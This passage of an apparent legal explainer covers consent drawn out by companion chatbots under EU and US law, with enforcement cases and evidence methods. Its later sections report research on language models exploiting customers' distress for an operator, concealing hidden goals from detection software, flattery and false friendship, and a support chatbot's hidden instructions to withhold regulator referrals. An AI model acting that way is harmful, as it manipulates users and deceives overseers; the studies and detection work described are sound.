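| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
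| What the user can do | Complain, have the data erased and claim compensation for damage | Complain to the authority; the Act itself gives no right to compensation |

The GDPR is therefore usually more useful to someone who regrets what she told a chatbot. The AI Act would matter more if the chatbot caused serious harm without misusing any data, for instance by isolating her from her family. The AI Act also lets authorities act against the firm that supplied the system, which may not be the controller of her data.

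### The duty to say that it is an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act applies whether or not anyone is harmed. Article 50(1) requires companies to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The transparency rules took effect in August 2026.

This duty would cover a companion that pretended to be human, such as the character that answered "yes" when the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked if it was human. But the user learns from the notice only that she is talking to an AI, not that the chatbot has instructions to ask about her health, or who will receive her answer. The GDPR requires the company to tell her those things.

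A label may also have less effect than lawmakers hoped. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites a study in which some people still took a chatbot for a human after it had said it was one. He also points to growing evidence that labels can deepen users' trust. The Commission accepts that deception may distort people's behaviour despite a label, and that the Article 5 ban can then apply, but only if the deception causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

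### Is the threshold too high?

Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, thinks the Act does not go far enough. He mainly worries about therapeutic chatbots, which could worsen a person's mental state over weeks, months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. He acknowledges that the Act covers accumulated harm, but doubts that it will prevent harm of this kind. The article *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) also describes Article 5 as limited in scope.

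The Commission's guidelines partly address Krook's concern. They recognise that psychological harm may build up unnoticed and tell authorities to consider cumulative effects, so an authority does not need to find a single message that was seriously harmful by itself. But a company is not responsible for harm from outside events that it could not foresee. If a lonely user becomes depressed after six months of using an AI companion, the company will point to other events in her life during that time.

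Others defend the threshold. The Commission considers a narrow ban appropriate given the severity of the penalties, and other laws still cover less harmful manipulation. The harm condition means that an app designed to keep people scrolling is not automatically illegal, although, as the independent guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* points out, a ban on "manipulative AI" sounds as if it would cover most of the consumer internet. A company that breaches Article 5 has to stop the practice and cannot fix the breach with better paperwork or a clearer notice.

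This defence is convincing for mildly manipulative design in general. It is weaker for a chatbot that secretly tries to obtain people's diagnoses, because a ban on that conduct could be narrow without requiring harm. Lawmakers took this approach when they amended the Act in 2026.

#### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR, which is still being negotiated. According to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, the Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems and added two bans, which have applied since 2 December. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and those that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent.

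Article 5(1)(a) and (b) still require significant harm, but neither new ban does. The ban on intimate images uses the GDPR's standard of explicit consent. If a romantic companion app persuaded a user to let it create a sexual image of her, whether the system was prohibited could depend on whether her consent was valid. How much persuasion makes consent invalid would then be an unsettled question under the AI Act, as it is under the GDPR.

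### Enforcement so far

National market surveillance authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone who suspects a breach. When a case affects several countries, the national authority must inform the Commission and the other authorities, and the Commission can decide whether the practice is prohibited.

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have opened a case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission announced the start of enforcement against prohibited practices only on 30 July 2026. On 24 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to the makers of general-purpose models, which the office oversees.

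The best-known inquiries under the Act concern safety incidents at AI laboratories rather than persuasion. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified these incidents as the Act's first test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. An earlier issue, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

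There are some signs of interest in companion chatbots. On 16 November the Advisory Forum, a group of outside experts who advise on the Act, discussed whether its future work should cover AI companions or AI agents. Two days later, member state representatives compared their experience with prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board, which coordinates national enforcement.

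## How does United States law treat consent obtained by persuasion?

In the United States, a company usually does not need consent to use what people tell its chatbot. Unlike the GDPR, federal law does not require a legal basis for every use of personal data, and it requires permission only in particular areas. HIPAA, the health privacy law, binds hospitals, doctors and insurers, but not a companion app that a consumer downloads. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13. About twenty states also have general privacy laws, and a few protect health data more strictly.

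If the woman with multiple sclerosis lived in the United States, an investigator would be more likely to ask whether the company had misled or harmed her than whether her "yes, please" was valid consent.

### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in Section 5 of the FTC Act. It has a separate test for each. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

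- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer.
- The consumer interprets it reasonably in the circumstances. If the company targets a particular group, such as children or seriously ill people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the claim. A company also usually cannot correct a misleading promise in the fine print. If a chatbot promises that a diagnosis will stay secret and its operator then uses the diagnosis for advertising, the FTC has a fairly simple case, even if the privacy policy was accurate.

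The company would probably dispute the second condition. Pennsylvania is suing Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over a character called Emilie that allegedly posed as a medical professional. According to the law firm Dechert, Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers, so users cannot reasonably claim to have relied on what a character told them. This defence works better against a claim about a false medical licence than one about a false promise of secrecy, because users who know that Emilie is fictional still do not know who at the company can read their messages.

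Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice can meet this test without involving a false statement.

The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness comes closest to addressing persuasion. Its examples of injury that people cannot reasonably avoid include undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers", such as selling fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. A chatbot that used a frightened user's illness to sell her worthless supplements would be a modern example.

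If the chatbot only drew out her diagnosis, the injury is harder to show. The 1980 statement excludes trivial and speculative harm, and usually emotional harm too. But in 2024 a federal court in Idaho let the FTC's case against the location data broker Kochava proceed, accepting that a severe enough invasion of privacy can be a substantial injury. Selling her diagnosis to advertisers might therefore qualify, but keeping it so the chatbot can ask about her next appointment almost certainly would not. The company would also point to the benefits, because, as the retired Texas judge John Browning (2026) points out, AI companions need extensive personal data to work well.

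### What counts as consent in FTC orders

When the FTC settles a case against a company, the settlement often requires the company to obtain "affirmative express consent" before it uses or shares certain data, and defines the term in detail.

The FTC alleged that the online therapy service BetterHelp urged visitors to fill in a questionnaire about their mental health and promised that their answers would "stay private between you and your counselor". According to the FTC, BetterHelp then shared information about them, including email addresses and the fact that they had sought therapy, with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million under a 2023 order without admitting wrongdoing.

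The order's definition of consent has the same four elements as the GDPR's. It excludes agreement shown by closing or hovering over a message, as well as agreement obtained through an interface that has the effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making, or choice". The FTC used a similar definition in its order against General Motors over drivers' location data, which it finalised in January 2026.

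A chat in which the company makes its request is arguably part of the interface, so a chatbot that kept asking after a refusal could breach such an order. The definition binds only the company named in the order, though others can treat it as a guide to what the FTC considers good practice. The order also bans BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising, even with a user's consent.

### Epic Games and Amazon Prime

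The FTC's best-known dark-pattern cases concern money rather than data. In December 2022 Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million in two settlements, including $245 million for refunds to players. The FTC alleged that a confusing button layout led people to buy items with a single press, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview an item. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

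The other $275 million was a penalty for breaching COPPA. In the same case, the FTC alleged that it was unfair for Fortnite to turn on voice and text chat by default, which put children and teenagers in contact with strangers. Epic had to turn chat off until a parent, or the teenager, gave affirmative express consent.

The Amazon case relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which regulates online subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. Mondaq's *FTC's Click to Cancel Rule Gets New Life* explains that a seller may charge for such a subscription only if it discloses all material terms before collecting billing information, obtains the customer's express informed consent and provides a simple way to stop the charges.

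The FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent. A prominent button offering free delivery also signed shoppers up for Prime, while the option to buy without joining was harder to find. Cancelling meant clicking through a long process that Amazon staff called "Iliad". In September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. Days into the trial, Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. According to JD Supra's *FTC Steps Up Subscription Enforcement After "Click to Cancel" Rule Struck Down*, the settlement requires clear disclosures before billing, express informed consent and simple cancellation.

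#### From screens to dialogue

The Epic case is a weak precedent for persuasion because a user who types "sure" means to agree, unlike the players who pressed the wrong button.

Amazon's conduct was closer to persuasion. The settlement bars it from using a button labelled "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which made refusing sound foolish. A chatbot can make refusing sound foolish too. The judge's ruling on the order of events also applies easily to chatbots, because one that draws out a diagnosis before explaining its uses has the same fault as a shop that takes card details before describing the subscription. However, ROSCA covers only charges, so it would apply if the chatbot talked a user into a paid plan, but not if it talked her into revealing her illness.

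Older FTC orders show what kind of agreement the agency wants. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *The Roach Motel*, the order against the children's learning service ABCmouse, which paid $10 million, required the company to get customers' agreement to the subscription alone, through a check box, signature or "substantially similar method." A typed "I consent" in reply to a separate request might be similar enough, but a "sure" in the middle of a chat would not be.

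The FTC has also acted against companies over deceptive messages. In 2014 it settled with JDI Dating, whose websites sent members messages from fake, computer-generated profiles so that they would pay to reply. In a more recent case, it accuses the app Sendit of unlawfully collecting children's data and of using fake messages to trick young users into buying subscriptions. That case was still in court in May 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Consumer Protection Update* (2026). Both cases depend on users falsely believing that a real person had written to them. A companion chatbot that discloses it is software does not create that belief, so these cases offer little help in challenging consent obtained through sympathy alone.

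### California, Colorado and Washington

California was among the first states to address dark patterns in its definition of consent. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". An interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing a person's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The company's intention is relevant but not decisive. A company that knows about such an effect and leaves the interface unchanged may be in breach even if it meant no harm.

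The state's regulations apply this test to any method of obtaining consent, so it should cover a question asked in a chat. They require plain language and choices of equal weight. A choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later" fails because it gives no way to refuse. A companion chatbot that accepts "yes" at once but answers "no" with "maybe tomorrow, then?" offers much the same choice.

California's privacy agency fined the carmaker Honda $632,500 in March 2025, partly because its website let people accept advertising cookies in one step but made them take two to refuse. In early 2026 it fined PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets to high school events, $1.1 million. Students and parents had to agree to tracking before they could use their tickets. The agency could count the steps in the first case and see in the second that people could not refuse, so it did not have to study anyone's state of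 mind.

The strict definition gives adults limited protection because Californian companies often do not need consent. A user can tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information, but the company does not have to ask her first. It needs consent mainly for uses that she would not reasonably expect, for selling the data of children under 16, and for selling or sharing data after she has opted out.

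Colorado is stricter on both points. Its privacy act requires the companies it covers to get consent before they process sensitive data, including a diagnosis. Its rules also tell companies to avoid "emotionally manipulative language" in consent requests, and give the example of a choice between "I accept, I want to help endangered species" and "No, I don't care about animals". California's agency proposed to ban wording that guilts or shames people into a choice, but removed this from its final rules.

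In another of Colorado's examples, an app mentions saving lives when it asks for sensitive data to target advertisements, which may be manipulative if the life-saving function does not need the data. A companion chatbot that says "I only want to look after you" when the company wants the data for marketing may be manipulative for the same reason. Colorado also expects companies to consider the vulnerabilities of their audience, and does not accept that a design is fair merely because it is common. However, these rules apply to the wording of the choice and, like the EDPB's guidelines, do not limit how warm the preceding conversation may be.

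Washington State's My Health My Data Act may be the strongest American law for the woman with multiple sclerosis. A company needs her consent to collect her health data, unless the data are needed for a service she has requested, and separate consent to share them. To sell them, it needs a signed authorisation that names the buyer. Consent obtained through deceptive design is not valid, and individuals can sue.

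### The FTC and chatbots

In a May 2023 blog post called *The Luring Test*, FTC lawyer Michael Atleson warned that people tend to trust chatbots and that companies could exploit this trust to steer them into harmful decisions. In June 2024 he told companies not to use people's attachment to avatars and bots for commercial manipulation, and noted that such bots can collect or infer intensely personal information. These posts express staff views and do not bind the agency or the courts.

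In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI, the chatbot in the later Cologne case, to the Department of Justice, citing alleged risks to young users. The FTC did not publish the complaint, and the department does not appear to have sued.

The FTC's most relevant inquiry began on 11 September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. It also noted that chatbots can imitate human feelings and so lead people, especially children, to trust them as friends. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they do not imply that any of the companies broke the law.

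In October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer harms, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that each was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC mainly requested information about security incidents and safeguards. The FTC also requested marketing materials and documents on privacy policies, so the investigation could turn up evidence of what the companies promised users. Nothing reported suggests that the FTC is examining how chatbots persuade people to confide.

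### State laws on companion chatbots

States have acted faster than the federal government, mostly to protect users from self-harm and from mistaking a chatbot for a person. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

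California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could otherwise be misled. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These rules do not limit what a chatbot may ask or what the company may do with the answers.

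A Washington law that takes effect in January 2027 deals more directly with manipulation. It prohibits companion chatbots from using certain techniques on minors to prolong an emotional relationship, such as simulating guilt or loneliness when a young user wants to leave. It does not protect adults, and it addresses emotional attachment rather than data.

The case closest to an elicited disclosure is Kentucky's January 2026 suit against Character Technologies, which Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described as the first state action against an AI chatbot. The suit uses older, more general laws, but it also relies on the state's new Consumer Data Protection Act, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*. The Record reported that the state alleges the company did not obtain parents'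 consent and that young children were therefore "induced to disclose personal and sensitive information" in long conversations. The company responded that it was reviewing the allegations and had invested significantly in safety features for minors.

Kentucky describes persuasion but may not need to prove it. If the company knowingly collected a young child's data without a parent's consent, the collection was unlawful whether the child volunteered the information or the chatbot persuaded the child to share it. The persuasive design matters more to the state's separate claims that the company misled consumers. No court appears to have decided any of these points.

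### The sale of Character.AI users' chats

In October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy and offered its platform for sale, including users' chats with fictional friends, therapists and lovers. The dispute over the sale is the first large test of whether the permission users gave one chatbot company passes to a buyer they had never heard of.

Federal bankruptcy law does not require each user's consent to a sale of personal information. It restricts the sale if the company's privacy policy, as in effect when the bankruptcy case began, prohibited transfers to outsiders. The court can then approve the sale only if it is consistent with the policy, or if the court has heard from an independent privacy ombudsman and found no proof that the sale would break other laws. The parties in the Character.AI case therefore argued mostly about what the policy meant.

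The policy was ambiguous about selling data. According to Constantin's *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (2026), the company told users that it did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration". But the policy also allowed it to disclose information in connection with a merger or a sale of its assets. The US Trustee, the part of the Department of Justice that oversees bankruptcies, objected that permission to "disclose" data is not clearly permission to sell them. The company had also updated the policy on 1 July, when it was apparently already looking for a buyer. According to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed* (2026), the company replied that its policy permitted the sale, but that it was willing to accept an ombudsman in appropriate circumstances.

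When testers asked a Character.AI chatbot whether it would share what they told it, it answered "Not without your explicit permission", according to the Trustee's filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). State attorneys general had put this answer before the court, along with a promise of secrecy from a therapist character like those the Consumer Federation of America had tested. Such promises could count against the company under the deception test because they are likely to affect what people reveal. They carry less weight in the bankruptcy than the written policy does, because what a character invents is not obviously a company policy.

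The first contract with a buyer left users little room to object. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed one day before Character Technologies chose it as the opening bidder, agreed to pay $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the deal depended on a court order that transferred the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character Technologies made promises to the buyer about the privacy consents it had obtained, but those promises expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy commitments for the period after the sale.

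*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the company's sale of user chats, arguing that state law barred the sale of sensitive chats and of any chats that users had written as minors. The deal covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would also have received the risk scores that the company had assigned to users it had flagged, possibly including people who had talked about suicide.

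In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the Character.AI Team denied that the company was selling data to a data buyer. The new owner would run the same service, and the chats would move with it so that users could keep their characters and histories. This argument deserves some weight, since someone who has talked to a companion for two years might well prefer the transfer to losing it. But the company could have asked users whether they agreed. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that users should at least have to opt in to the transfer of their data. A new owner could message each user and delete the chats of anyone who did not agree, though many people would never answer, and the platform would be worth less.

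The states partly succeeded. The court approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder after the company revealed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it, and the US Trustee appointed a privacy ombudsman. Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Under the announced terms, the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of users under 18, but it will receive adults' chats if the court approves the sale after a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

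Another bankruptcy sale had stronger privacy terms. In June 2025 a Missouri court approved the sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe, which had about 13 million customers. The buyer was a non-profit organisation headed by the company's co-founder (*In re 23andMe Holding Co*), and it had promised to keep the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data. Customers' earlier choices therefore still had some effect, even though nobody asked them to consent again.

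Leaving minors' chats out of the sale does not settle what happens to models that learned from them. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should find out how the company built its models before the sale. The FTC has ordered companies to destroy models before, including in a 2022 case about an app from the diet company WW that had collected children's data without parental consent. Character Technologies told its buyer that it had records of which consents and policies applied to the data behind each model, so those consents could be checked.

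Under the GDPR, the old consent would probably not have covered the new company, because no consent request could have named a company that did not yet exist. A buyer of the assets would normally need new explicit consent for health data. This might differ if an investor bought the original company rather than its assets, because the controller would stay the same.

### Who would catch the "sure" example?

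A woman with multiple sclerosis typed "sure" when her chatbot offered to remember her diagnosis and share it with partners to "help you better". US state laws would treat that answer very differently.

| Law | Who has to show what | Likely result for "sure" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | The company must show that the consent met every condition | Invalid for both purposes |
| FTC, deception | The FTC must show a misleading and material claim or omission | Unlawful if "help you better" hid another purpose, such as advertising |
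| FTC, unfairness | The FTC must show substantial injury that she could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Unlawful only if the sharing harmed her or was likely to |
| California | The state must show that the company needed consent and did not have it | Remembering is probably lawful without consent; sharing may depend on whether she expected it or had opted out |
| Colorado | The company needs consent for health data; the state must prove a breach | Invalid, because she did not learn who was asking or for what purposes |
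| Washington | The company needs separate consent to share health data; the state or the user must prove a breach | Invalid for sharing; remembering may be part of the service she requested |

An EU authority could decide the case from the transcript alone, because the question was too vague for valid consent regardless of what the company did next. The FTC would have to find out who the partners were and what they received. It can demand documents that show this, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It could obtain penalties from Epic and Amazon because COPPA and ROSCA authorize them. The woman cannot sue under the FTC Act herself.

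United States and European law differ more if the company corrects its consent request. Suppose the request is complete and accurate, and the user types "I consent" after three months of nightly conversations. The FTC would have no false statement to rely on and would need evidence of substantial injury. A European authority could still ask whether the user was free to refuse, and the company would have to answer.

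## How can anyone prove that an AI exploited a user?

The proof required depends on which law applies. A data protection authority can often win a case without showing that a chatbot manipulated anyone. A user who seeks compensation for the manipulation itself has a much harder task, and the company usually holds the best evidence.

### Who has to prove what

Under Article 7(1) of the GDPR, a controller that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. Article 5(2) also requires it to be able to show that it followed the basic principles, such as lawfulness and fairness. If the woman with multiple sclerosis complains about the use of her diagnosis, the authority can begin by asking the company what its chatbot told her and what she answered. If the company cannot show this, it will lose the case, as Orange România did.

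The authority can also stop as soon as it finds one fault. If the chatbot never explained why the company wanted the diagnosis, her consent was not informed, and the authority doesn't need to find out whether she also felt pressured. The transcript would show that the explanation was missing, but proving impaired judgement would take expert evidence, which the company could dispute for years. Stopping early saves time, but it lets a company correct its notice and keep the same persuasive chatbot. It also gives courts few chances to decide how much persuasion makes consent invalid.

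Authorities have to prove more under consumer law. In a typical case under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, they must show what the trader did and how it was likely to affect consumers' decisions. Article 12 makes false promises easier to prove, because it lets national courts and authorities require a trader to prove a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader fails. If a chatbot promises that nobody else will see a user's messages, the company may have to prove this.

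Under Article 5 of the AI Act, the authority has to prove that the technique was used, that it affected people's behaviour, and that it caused or was likely to cause significant harm.

### Claims for compensation

A user who claims damages under Article 82 of the GDPR needs an infringement, some damage and a causal link between the two. In principle she has to prove all three, according to Linklaters' *Allegation of fear does not justify compensation*.

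A user has some help in proving the infringement. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, December 2023), a case about hacked tax records, the Court of Justice held that the controller must prove that its security measures were appropriate, even in a claim for damages. The same should be true of consent, because Article 7(1) puts the burden of proving it on the controller. The controller also has to disprove fault. The legal blog Conflict of Laws describes a ruling, C-667/21, under which a controller avoids liability if it proves that it was not at fault for the damage.

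The damage does not have to be serious. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, May 2023), the Court rejected any minimum threshold, but it also held that an infringement alone is not enough for compensation. Arpalı (2026), in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non-Material Damages*, proposes two steps for claims based on fear or loss of control. The claimant would first identify the protected interest that was harmed, such as the privacy of her health, and then explain why, in her case, the distress goes beyond everyday worry about data. A claimant who says only "I feel uneasy" would probably fail. The woman with multiple sclerosis could say, more concretely, that she has told nobody at work about her diagnosis and that the company sent it to a dozen advertisers.

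Timelex's *Recent CJEU judgements concerning the right to compensation under Art. 82 GDPR* explains that she must show that the damage would not have occurred without the infringement. If her consent was invalid, the infringement is the company's unlawful use of her diagnosis, and she must link her distress to that use. She does not have to show that persuasion made her reveal the diagnosis unless she claims that the manipulation itself harmed her, for example as a breach of the duty of fairness.

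Arpalı points out that the company usually controls the facts a claimant needs, such as who had access to her data. German courts partly compensate for this with a "secondary burden of substantiation". If the claimant cannot get these facts, the company has to make reasonable inquiries and respond in detail, but the claimant still carries the burden of proof.

Awards can be small. In a November 2024 case about Facebook data that outsiders had collected in bulk, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for loss of control over the data alone. Few people would sue a chatbot company for that amount. Article 80 lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on her behalf and, if national law allows, to claim compensation. Member states can also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation, but the organisations cannot then claim compensation.

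### What the conversation can show

The transcript is the easiest evidence for a user to get because she can save it herself. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an outsider can learn from a conversation without seeing the system prompt.

One study first asked each of 15 language models to choose between two options in everyday situations. It then instructed the model, in its system prompt, to get the customer to take the option it had not chosen. The customer's message either mentioned a difficulty, such as being short of money, or stated the opposite. In one example, an airline's assistant had recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it told a customer that the voucher made sense because money was tight.

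Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's choice, and 12 of those used customers' distress or money worries to do so. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which pushed the operator's choice in at most about 2 per cent of replies. When customers had nobody to talk to, the models' most common exploitative tactic was to offer themselves as someone to rely on, but they did not exploit these customers more often than those with friends and family.

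The researchers then trained software to separate exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk. It was right 79 per cent of the time when given only the assistant's reply, and 83 per cent when also given the customer's message. Language models without this training were right at most 62 per cent of the time.

It was harder to tell whether the operator had asked for the push or the model had done it unprompted. The researchers measured how often the software ranked a reply that followed a hidden goal above one that did not, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The software scored over 90 per cent when the system prompt stated the goal openly. When the prompt also told the assistant to conceal the goal, the score fell to 61 per cent for the models used in training and 53 per cent for other models. Two people who tried the same task on 50 such replies got 56 and 66 per cent right. Training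 the software on several styles of instruction, including concealment, raised its score on unfamiliar models to 84 per cent.

An authority could use such software to choose which transcripts to read, but an error rate of about one in six is too high to decide a case. The tests also consisted of single replies to invented customers, and they concerned sales, not personal information. The software missed more exploitation when customers really were distressed or short of money. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and exploitative sentences share most of their words. This weakness matters more than the others for companion chatbots, because they comfort users all the time.

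#### The user's own account

People often don't notice when they are being manipulated, so their own accounts are unreliable evidence of it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of manipulative tactics. Participants could flag anything that seemed manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the manipulative messages.

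The least noticed and most effective tactic was excessive agreement and flattery. Participants flagged it 4 per cent of the time and followed the chatbot's recommendation 77 per cent of the time. They noticed more often when the chatbot implied that it had human feelings, but still followed 73 per cent of those recommendations.

A user's testimony that she never felt pressured does little to clear the company. A user who says she did feel pressured also needs other evidence, because she may have reinterpreted the conversation after learning what the company did with her data.

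### What the company's records can show

#### System prompts

A system prompt can show what the operator wanted. In October 2026, WIRED reported on hidden instructions for a support chatbot at Meta's WhatsApp. The findings came from Redact, a company that sells data deletion tools, whose founder described them in a blog post (Saltman, 2026, *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*).

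Redact read 545 of WhatsApp's help pages and found 102 blocks of text on 80 of them that browsers did not display. Most were harmless. For users who could not delete their accounts because they had lost their phone or number, one block instructed the chatbot: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Another instructed it not to refer to privacy laws such as the GDPR when a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, even if the user raised those laws first.

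According to Saltman, WhatsApp told WIRED that the text appeared on the pages because of a bug, and that it wanted its support chatbots "not to offer legal advice". That aim is reasonable, since chatbots can get the law wrong. But a chatbot can mention that a regulator exists without giving legal advice, as WhatsApp's own European privacy policy does.

These instructions concerned users' rights, and Redact did not report that the chatbot tried to draw out personal information. The case matters because an operator's instructions can keep information from users without leaving any trace in the conversation. A user who never hears about a regulator cannot tell that an instruction is the reason. Redact found the text only because of WhatsApp's mistake, and WhatsApp had removed it by 18 October, ten days after the discovery. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*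 (Rijo, 2026) reports that Redact had saved a copy of each page. The Internet Archive also has copies, so outsiders can still check the wording.

Companies can change a system prompt in minutes, so an investigator needs every version with its dates. The prompt also does not prove that the model followed it or influenced anyone. A vague prompt is weak evidence, because an instruction such as "Be warm and get to know the user" could be meant to make a chatbot a good companion or to help it gradually collect personal data.

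#### A/B tests, training objectives and internal messages

In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of its product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. If a companion company tested two greetings and found that one led more people to mention their health, its records would show both the effect and that the company knew about it. No outside study could match this, because the company's test would cover real users in real conversations. But if the company recorded only how long people kept chatting, the test would provide little evidence of what they revealed.

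Training objectives show what the company rewarded. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Williams and colleagues in which models trained on users' approval learned to target the people most open to manipulation. An objective such as "maximise the length of conversations" is therefore relevant evidence, but it does not prove that a particular user was misled.

Internal messages can show what staff understood. In the Amazon Prime case, staff had nicknamed the cancellation process "Iliad". A message such as "the sympathy version gets twice as many diagnoses" would be similarly damaging evidence against a company that makes AI companions. But one employee's joke does not establish company policy, and careful companies avoid putting such things in writing.

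### What benchmarks can show

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a standard set of tests that researchers run on many models. It contains 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including flattery and false friendship that keeps users coming back. The study tested 14 models and used three models to judge the answers. On average, manipulative behaviour appeared in 48 per cent of the conversations, from 30 per cent for the best model to 61 per cent for the worst. False friendship appeared in 77 per cent.

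These figures show that chatbots commonly behave this way when someone provokes them. They are weak evidence about a particular product, for several reasons:

- The prompts were adversarial, so ordinary users may meet the behaviour less often.
- Kran and colleagues could not test companies' private system prompts, which may make a model more manipulative or less.
- Newer models have replaced all 14.
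- No category covers attempts to obtain personal information.

DarkBench also collected one answer to each prompt, whereas a companion chatbot may build trust over months. *CogManip* (2026), which tests models over several exchanges, criticises safety benchmarks for relying mainly on single answers.

A benchmark also cannot show whether manipulation works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which a chatbot argued for one side of a question about public policy, money or health. How often the chatbot used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A company's benchmark score could therefore be a poor guide to how much its chatbot influences users.

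### Getting hold of the evidence

A user can ask for a copy of her personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The company normally has to answer within a month, and the first copy is free. She should receive her messages and anything the company has inferred about her, such as a note that she is lonely. She would probably not receive the general system prompt, because it contains nothing about her.

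Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can order a company to provide any information it needs, audit the company, and enter its premises to examine its equipment. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as relying on invalid consent. The authorities that enforce the AI Act can also demand documents and technical information, but their specific right to see source code covers only high-risk systems, and most companion apps are not high-risk. In the United States, the FTC can demand internal documents, as it did from OpenAI and Anthropic.

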